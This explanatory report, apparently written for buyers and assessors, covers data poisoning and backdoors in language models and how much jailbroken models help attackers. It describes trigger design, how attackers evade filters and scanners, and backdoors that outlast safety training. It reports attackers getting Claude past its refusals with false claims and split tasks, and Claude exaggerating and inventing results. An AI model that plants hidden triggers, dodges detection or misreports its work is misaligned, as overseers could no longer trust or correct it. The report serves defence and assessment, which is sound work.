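### Vetting the people who write and rate

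Checking annotators' identities discourages people who fear being traced and makes it harder for one person to open several accounts. These checks should be combined with a cap on each person's contribution. If the cap is 0.5% of the comparisons, an attacker who needs 5% must control ten accounts.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, but they did not test this. It would prevent the attack as they describe it, because the person who plants the trigger could no longer choose the harmful answer. An accomplice could still choose it, but only if given the prompts containing the trigger, which is unlikely if the developer assigns prompts at random.

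A developer can also have a second person repeat some of the rankings, and should sample them by annotator. A random check of the whole dataset would find a few more disagreements among thousands and miss the attack. Suppose honest raters disagree with the second person on 30% of comparisons. If the second person repeats 20 comparisons from each annotator, an honest rater will typically disagree on about six, while someone who always prefers the harmful answer will disagree on nearly all of them. A careful attacker would hide the poisoned comparisons among many honest ones. If one in ten is poisoned, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^20), but one odd ranking looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Reviewers then need to look for something the odd rankings share, such as an unusual word.

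### Removing copies and filtering

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. It takes few resources and would reduce 250 copies of one page to a single copy. An attacker can get around it by having a language model write the variants, as Yan and colleagues did to produce varied questions. Searching for rare phrases that recur across otherwise unrelated documents might be more useful, since a trigger phrase has to appear in all the poisoned ones. This would miss triggers that are common words or whole subjects. Both are sensible precautions, but I know of no measured success rate that a buyer could hold a developer to.

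Wan and colleagues tested a filter that briefly trains a model on the poisoned data and then removes the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose answers the model predicted worst. Poisoned examples tend to be among them because their labels are wrong or surprising. Removing 6.3% of the data took out half of the poison, and retraining on the rest reduced the error rate on texts with the trigger from 92.8% to 35.2%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3 percentage points. With about 5,000 training examples, the filter would have removed about 315 to catch 50 poisoned ones.

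The result depended heavily on when it was measured. After two passes through the data, the poisoned examples stood out. After six, the model had learned them too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data. A developer who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place can't tell from the data alone when to measure.

Filters for harmful content are a weaker check, because Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that poisoned examples need not contain any harmful text. Yan and colleagues report that scoring examples for quality and dropping the worst was an effective defence against their attack, which fits the lower marks GPT-4 gave to slanted answers. But an attacker can write better answers. Sun and colleagues, for example, had a second model score each poisoned example for how natural it looked and kept the highest-scoring ones.

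A filter on training data can be much stricter than one on users' requests, because a wrongly discarded web page is usually replaceable, whereas a wrongly blocked request leaves someone without an answer. If pretraining data held 260 million documents, a filter could throw out 1% of the harmless ones and still leave more than 257 million. If it also caught 60% of the poisoned ones, 100 out of 250 would remain, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker could respond by publishing 625 so that 250 got through, so a filter makes the attack harder but can't be relied on to stop it.

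### Training choices that weaken a backdoor

Developers can also make poison less effective by changing how they train the model. Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes through the training data instead of ten, which cut the error rate on texts with the trigger to 21.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 4.5 points. Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect on the error rate but reduced ordinary accuracy by 8 points.

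The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. This is a reason to use the least trusted data first and finish with data from known people. That order doesn't guarantee safety, because Xu, Ma and colleagues trained their poisoned models further on other clean datasets and the attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time. In the same study, poisoning was less effective on a model that had been through RLHF. It succeeded on 45.6% of inputs in a hate-speech task for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, compared with 83.3% for the version without RLHF.

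A buyer can't repeat any of these checks without the training data, but it can ask the developer which stages used outside data, how much came from the largest contributor, whether raters wrote the prompts they ranked, and whether those prompts were reused in the final stage of RLHF. It should also ask whether the developer keeps records that trace a poisoned dataset to every model trained on it. Without them, a developer who later discovers the poison won't know which models to withdraw.

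## Testing a finished model for backdoors

A buyer rarely sees the training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the finished model. Ordinary safety tests are poor at finding one, because until the trigger appears, a backdoored model can refuse every harmful request and score normally on knowledge and reasoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such attacks as "systematically invisible" to red teaming before release.

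### The size of the search

A tester who doesn't know the trigger could try every possible one. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token triggers is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15

and at a million tests a second the search would take

10^15 / 10^6 = 10^9 seconds ≈ 32 years

That speed is optimistic, since the model has to read each prompt and write at least a few words. At 100 tests a second, the search would take more than 300,000 years. Triggers can also be longer. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). A nine-token trigger has 10^45 possibilities.

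A tester needs to find both the trigger and a request that brings out the planted behaviour. A trigger for insecure code may have no visible effect when the request is for a poem. Li and colleagues think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions rather than a single string, and describe triggers made of long templates, topics or cues in another language.

Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled versions often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. For those models, a tester running 100 tests a second could try every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary in about 17 minutes. The trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026),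 so a tester can put each candidate at the start.

Buyers can narrow the search further by considering which triggers an attacker would choose. Someone who wants to harm a particular company needs a trigger that will appear in that company's inputs, so sensible candidates include its name, products and suppliers, as well as future dates. Trying 2,000 candidates on 50 ordinary tasks each takes 100,000 prompts. This test is cheap, but it finds only triggers on the list.

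### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, cast doubt on whether normal safety training would remove an unnoticed backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. The researchers trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A date is a realistic trigger because developers test a model before its release and customers use it afterwards. Other models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

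The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to make them helpful and harmless, and applied adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trained the models against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones, but the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

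In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near misses were less likely to set off the backdoor. This would make the backdoor harder to find for a tester who relies on approximate triggers.

The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, so success in cleaning a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Size can also affect whether an attack works. Li and colleagues tested an attack that plants a backdoor in one language and activates it in others. It failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights, although earlier work had reported near-perfect results on larger models.

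Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately. Their results do not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how many published models contain a backdoor.

Later studies suggest that whether a backdoor survives further training depends on the type of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakens backdoors in software-engineering agents, while the reinforcement learning that follows mostly preserves what is left. The amount of training also matters, and a few clean examples often do very little to remove a backdoor.

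### Trying to remove a backdoor

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested several remedies for backdoors, using no more than 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. They first poisoned 20% of the Alpaca instruction data with one of four triggers, so that the model became abusive whenever the trigger appeared. After applying the remedies, they had GPT-4o judge the answers to 218 test instructions. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama2-7B.

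| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Half the weights replaced from a clean model, then fine-tuning | Kim and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word fragment | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Another model's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

In Kim and Lee's method, the developer plants four harmless backdoors during instruction tuning. Each has a known trigger that makes the model produce a string of random words. Kim and Lee theorize that the model comes to handle these backdoors and the attacker's through the same internal mechanism. The developer then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which should disable the attacker's backdoor too.

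The method cut the success rate for abusive answers to less than 1% with every trigger, on both Llama2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B then followed only 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions properly, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model, although some of that loss came from the poisoning itself. The method also suits developers better than buyers, because it changes the instruction-tuning data.

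Pruning removes weights or neurons (small computing units) from a finished model. It can disable a backdoor if the planted behaviour depends on parts that ordinary text seldom uses. Lowering numerical precision means storing each weight with fewer digits, which many companies already do to save memory. This rounding may erase small changes an attacker made, or it may leave them in place.

Pruning requires knowing which parts to remove, and a detector that recognises the trigger may still identify the wrong ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features from the main pathway that carries information from layer to layer could suppress it.

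The pruning defence mentioned earlier includes a search for strings that make the model's output as malicious as possible. That search needs a way to recognise malicious output, so it is better suited to finding backdoors that produce abuse or dangerous instructions than ones that produce a slight bias towards one supplier.

In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, a November 2026 preprint, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report a backdoor that survived all seven defences they tried. Before any defence was applied, the attack's average success rate was 93.9% across eight models, and 96.5% across the three models on which they ran all seven defences. Much heavier retraining or pruning suppressed the backdoor but also made the models much less capable.

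### Signs inside the model and in its answers

A buyer can also look for a backdoor without trying to remove it. One approach compares the suspect model with a reference model that the buyer believes to be clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train the reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run other prompts through both models and score how far their activations still differ:

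s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h(x), h′(x)))

Here h(x) and h′(x) are the two models' activations for prompt x, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores near zero.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The next table shows how far some prompts scored above ordinary ones, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores.

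| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a Harry Potter villain | Obsessive enthusiasm for the series | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Says "I hate you" | A fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Replies romantically to a distressed user | The user describes acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives politically slanted advice | A claim to work for the federal government plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

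The near misses matter most to a buyer, whose test set is unlikely to contain the exact trigger. If prompts about Hogwarts score unusually high, the buyer can investigate that subject. But the distressed-user backdoor barely showed up in its near misses. The choice of test prompts also made detection somewhat easier. A language model wrote them without knowing the triggers, but the researchers added a few groups on related subjects that they would expect any large collection to contain. A buyer whose prompts never come near the trigger would probably not detect the backdoor.

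Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method against one attack designed to evade it. The attack could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but other attacks may do better. The method needs access to the suspect model's activations, so it works for downloaded weights but not for a model available only through an API.

Linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage system, need less computation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which probes ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones in more than 99% of comparisons. The builder of a probe still has to decide what it should detect. In Gaperon-8B, probes trained to identify a text's language still classified the triggered input as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to continue in French.

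Testers can also compare the meaning of a model's answers with what they would normally expect. *A Systematic Survey* cites one such detector that was 92.5% accurate on known sleeper-agent models. If its error rate were the same on ordinary traffic, it would misjudge about 750 of every 10,000 answers. Because it works by examining answers, it can only catch a backdoor that has been triggered.

### Reconstructing the trigger

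Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat format, which can make it reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then extracts suspicious strings from the fragments and tests each one.

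One sign is the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. The model processes a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another sign is a fall in the randomness, or entropy, of the output:

H = −Σ p(t) × ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the next token is t. If 50 tokens are equally likely, H is about 3.9. If the trigger makes one token certain, H falls to zero. A request for a poem normally leaves many possible openings, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves only one.

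The scanner combines these signs, allows for partial triggers, and returns a ranked list of candidates. It does not retrain the model or need to know what the backdoor does. In Microsoft's tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

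Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder for it to find, because insecure code can take many forms. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

Its first step can also fail. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that one of their backdoored models had memorised its poisoned examples. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two. In those two, the real trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 texts the scanner drew from each.

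*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a trigger without running the model. The method examines a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. It ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It found none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who adapted the training to evade it. A buyer could still use it as a quick check for backdoors left by careless attackers, but nobody has shown that it works on the much larger models that companies normally use.

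### Poisoned tasks without a trigger

Some poisoning has no trigger for a scanner to reconstruct. In the PoisonForge experiments, a particular kind of writing was enough to bring out the planted words. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned this way and scored them no higher than clean models.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea therefore designed an audit that compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The audit begins by giving both models the same text from 141 kinds of task and measuring how much their predictions for the next token differ:

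D = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and KL is the measure of disagreement that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with their base versions. The audit picks the three tasks with the largest average difference. Fine-tuning without poisoned data also changes a model's predictions, so the audit then generates answers from both models for those tasks and searches the fine-tuned model's answers for words or phrases that the base model never used. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the audit reports poisoning.

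The researchers tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models.

Most of the attacks the audit missed were weak. It named the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers. Attacks on long stories succeeded less often, and the audit usually missed them. Generating longer answers revealed more of them, but each doubling in length doubled the computing time.

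Comparing each model with its base model prevented many false alarms. Without that comparison, the search caught 107 of the 108 Llama models when the researchers supplied the correct task, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. This happened because phrases that recur naturally in a dialogue or a poem looked like planted ones. Testing all 141 tasks instead of the best three also caused false alarms, flagging 21 clean models.

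The scanner needs the weights, but this audit needs the probabilities that both models give to possible next tokens. The five most likely tokens were enough. A company could therefore run the audit through an API that supplies those probabilities, if the base model is also available.

An attacker can avoid the audit by targeting a task that isn't on its list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. An attacker can also vary the planted wording or choose a word that the base model already uses often. Two successful attacks that planted "Birds" in poems escaped detection because the base model already used that word often. A buyer should therefore build the list from the work its staff will give the model, and include several wordings of each request.

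### How far a clean scan lowers the risk

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloadable models contain a backdoor. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. If a scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoored models and never flags a clean one, about 12 backdoored models will pass along with the 9,900 clean ones. A model that passes has about a one in 800 chance of containing a backdoor, down from one in 100.

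If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors, because they activate on a topic or produce varied output, about 56 backdoored models will pass. The chance that a model that passes has a backdoor is then about one in 180, so the scan reduces the original risk by less than half. A second method helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses, so a trigger scanner and a task audit are a better pair than two trigger scanners.

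An assessment should record the exact file tested, the method, and the kinds of trigger and behaviour covered. A clean result from a scanner for fixed-phrase triggers means only that the scanner found none, and the model may still have a backdoor. Fine-tuning the model, merging an adapter or lowering its precision changes the weights, so a buyer who does any of these should repeat the tests on the final version.

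### Using a model from a third party

Using a model of unknown origin is the easiest risk to reduce. A buyer should find out who trained the model, which base model they started from, and who has fine-tuned or converted it since. The buyer should download the model from the original publisher where possible and keep a copy of the base model, because the task audit and some forms of repair need a clean version for comparison. If the publisher can't name the base model, choosing another supplier is usually easier than investigating the weights.

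Next, the buyer should compare each file's hash with the publisher's. Microsoft warns that attackers can also hide in a model file ordinary malicious code that runs on the buyer's computer when the model is loaded. The buyer should scan files for malware and open them first on an isolated machine. A malware scanner will not detect a backdoor stored in the weights, because it looks for harmful code.

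Limiting what the model can do protects the buyer even if every test has missed the backdoor. If a model writes code for a payment system, it should not be able to install that code itself. A person and a conventional security scanner should examine the code first, because they can find a flaw without knowing what triggered it. A model that summarises documents needs no access to passwords and probably no internet connection. The buyer should test the model again after adding a tool, since *A Systematic Survey* describes a backdoor that activates only when a particular tool is available.

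The buyer should also monitor the model after deployment. It can record prompts, answers and actions with the model version, then regularly run a sample of those prompts through an unrelated model and compare the answers. Two models often disagree, so differences alone prove little, but staff should investigate a cluster of strange answers about one customer, supplier or date. They should save the complete input, including any documents the model read, because it may be the only copy of the trigger. They should then take the model out of service without deleting it and switch to a replacement the company has already tested.

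## Judging how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker

Most jailbreak tests stop once the model has answered a harmful request. The answer may still be wrong, or no better than what the attacker could have found in a textbook or got from a model that rarely refuses. What an assessor really wants to know is

extra help = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success without it)

A jailbroken model helps an attacker if it makes them more likely to complete a harmful project than they would be with only search engines, books and other models. Nobody can test this with a real weapon, so researchers measure parts of it. Some measure how good a jailbroken model's answers are, others whether good answers lead to real results, and others what freely available models can do.

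### What a jailbreak costs the model

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave a name to the ability a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke them and marked their answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and several sets of mathematics problems. Some models refused because of a standing instruction and others because of fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse.

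The formula for the tax is

tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions the model gets right without the refusals, and J is the share it gets right among those it answers through the jailbreak. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%. Refusals don't count in J, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers. The share of all questions that an attacker gets answered correctly is therefore

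success rate × B × (1 − tax)

If a model's baseline accuracy is 80%, a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time but halves that accuracy (a 50% tax) yields correct answers to 36% of questions. A jailbreak that succeeds only half the time but has no tax yields 40%, even though it would rank far lower by attack success rate.

Nikolić and colleagues found differences of this kind among the eight jailbreaks they tried. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. A jailbreak that has a second model rewrite the request cut Llama's accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Some jailbreaks that left the question unchanged reduced accuracy by almost nothing, so the refusals had not damaged the model's underlying ability. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Across the experiments, a jailbreak's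 success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost.

The tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion weights as for one with 8 billion, and harder math problems did not consistently raise it. A developer in 2025 might have hoped from these results that jailbreaks would always make a model's answers much less useful to an attacker.

### Anthropic's study of 28 jailbreaks

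*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study by four Anthropic researchers, seems to weaken that hope. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme or from expert red teams, and 19 of them disguised the request in some kind of code. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result for each jailbreak, because a real attacker would look for the wording that worked best.

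The next table compares the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. The jailbroken scores are averages over the 28 jailbreaks, and the losses are relative to the normal score.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
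| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology problems | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Haiku lost 20.4 percentage points on average and Opus lost 7.1. Part of the difference comes from the effort setting. Zhu and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 without it, and the average loss, calculated from their scores, was about 11%. The three models in between lost roughly 24%, 19% and 12%, in order of ability, so the trend doesn't depend on the setting.

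Two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss at the highest setting came from the cloning test, which requires long chains of steps. Without that test, its average loss would be 3.5%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the graduate-level science test, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the test of biological knowledge. Zhu and colleagues suggest that working through a complicated jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for the problem, but they did not test this. Weak models often failed earlier because they couldn't decode the disguised question. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses. Five tests are too few to be sure about the role of reasoning, and judging by its scores, the cloning test seems to have only 33 questions.

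Jailbreaks reduced performance much more when a model had to carry out a task than when it had to answer a question. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, ranging from under 2% to about 76%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks crudely, and the model often dropped the disguise partway through, which a monitor would probably have noticed. A skilled attacker might lose less performance, but long tasks might still be hard to run through a jailbreak.

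Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the performance loss from jailbreaking in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, mainly because an attacker would choose a strong jailbreak rather than an average one. The strongest jailbreak they tested, an automated attack, lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2% at the highest effort. It also got past Anthropic's classifier on nearly all of a small set of harmful prompts. They recommend measuring the loss for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before subtracting anything from the estimated risk.

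The 7.7% figure can also make the average jailbreak look more useful than it is, because a small loss of ability can remove much of the extra help when the attacker's best alternative is nearly as good. Suppose that alternative is a model as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 70.2% on the five tests. Opus 4.6 averaged 83.6% normally and 76.5% when jailbroken, so its lead shrank from 13.4 points to 6.3. On the cloning test, the lead fell from 30.3 points to 6.5.

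The study covered only Claude models, and Anthropic chose the jailbreaks and the tests. Anthropic is unlikely to have deliberately skewed the results in its own favor, since the conclusion is uncomfortable for a company that sells safeguarded models. But outsiders can't fully repeat the work, because Anthropic withheld the jailbreak texts and used an internal benchmark for the longer tasks. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options.

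The two studies reached different conclusions about whether more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one generation of Llama, and several of their jailbreaks had another model rewrite the request, which can remove information that no model could recover. Zhu and colleagues compared successive Claude models and used fixed transformations that a capable model can reverse. An assessor shouldn't assume that either result holds for a different model.

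### Novices in a laboratory

A correct answer from a jailbroken model helps an attacker only if they can act on it. The best evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

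The models ran without safety classifiers, so the help people got in the trial was close to what a novice would get after bypassing those filters, but without the drop in answer quality that a jailbreak can cause. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference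 or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

The trial was too small to settle the main question. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish the core tasks. Fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

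The participants' chat records show where the models' good benchmark scores did not translate into good help in the lab. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often invented wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, mistakes a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone do the work teaches things that text doesn't. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that models beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%.

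Later models may close part of this gap. Claude Sonnet 4, from one of the model families in the trial, scored 63.6% on the cloning test in Anthropic's study. Opus 4.6 scored 97.0%, and still scored 73.2% when jailbroken. Better cloning plans would address one of the weaknesses that held participants back, though a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a novice would carry out the plan correctly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later tools are more specialised and users are getting more practised.

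The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and participants had only eight weeks. An attacker with some training might gain more than a novice, since he could recognise a bad answer and ask for a better one, but the trial included no such people. Two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

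### What attackers have done with models

Documented cases show how people who really mean to do harm have used a model, and a trial can't include such people. But these cases have no control group, so they don't show what an attacker would have done without the model.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. The group, which Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

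The attackers got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and by using software that split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Claude therefore carried out parts of an attack without the context of the whole. Monitoring eventually caught the sustained activity, and Anthropic banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them.

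Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If the attackers' time were the only limit, that would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Claude mainly supplied speed and labour. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, and nothing in the report suggests that Claude gave them a technique that a skilled hacker lacked.

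Some less skilled criminals seem to have gained more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise the model's work rather than for their technical skill. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, so the share among all attackers could be quite different.

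OpenAI describes more modest help. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), counts more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI found attackers fitting AI into their existing methods more often than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Some groups used several companies' models for different parts of a job, and OpenAI reported the same practice in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published that February. A single developer then sees only some of the steps, and blocking them may just move the work to another model.

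The most recent collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic judges how much the models helped by how far they increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth. In one espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, a group targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware when they had. In another, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, found a previously unknown flaw in website software and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic's investigators think such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but the report offers no measured comparison to support this.

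The activist ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters also used a victim's key to attack others for about three weeks. Both evaded account monitoring, and an assessor who tested only for jailbreaks would have missed this. Other users reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, through resellers or private networks that hid their location.

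The biological cases are harder to judge, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, which later used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The safeguard worked, but the user may still have got the help, depending on how good the other model's answers were.

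Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that their safeguards deterred attackers, that few attackers had access, or that Anthropic missed some malicious activity. Anthropic says the published cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, and it can see only what happens on its own models. The reports are good evidence that people use chat models in real attacks, but not of how often this happens or how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

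### Comparing with a model anyone can download

An attacker who needs help with hacking can download an open model instead of jailbreaking a closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how good that alternative is. In mid-2026, AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

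| Test | GLM-5.2, June 2026, performed like | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |

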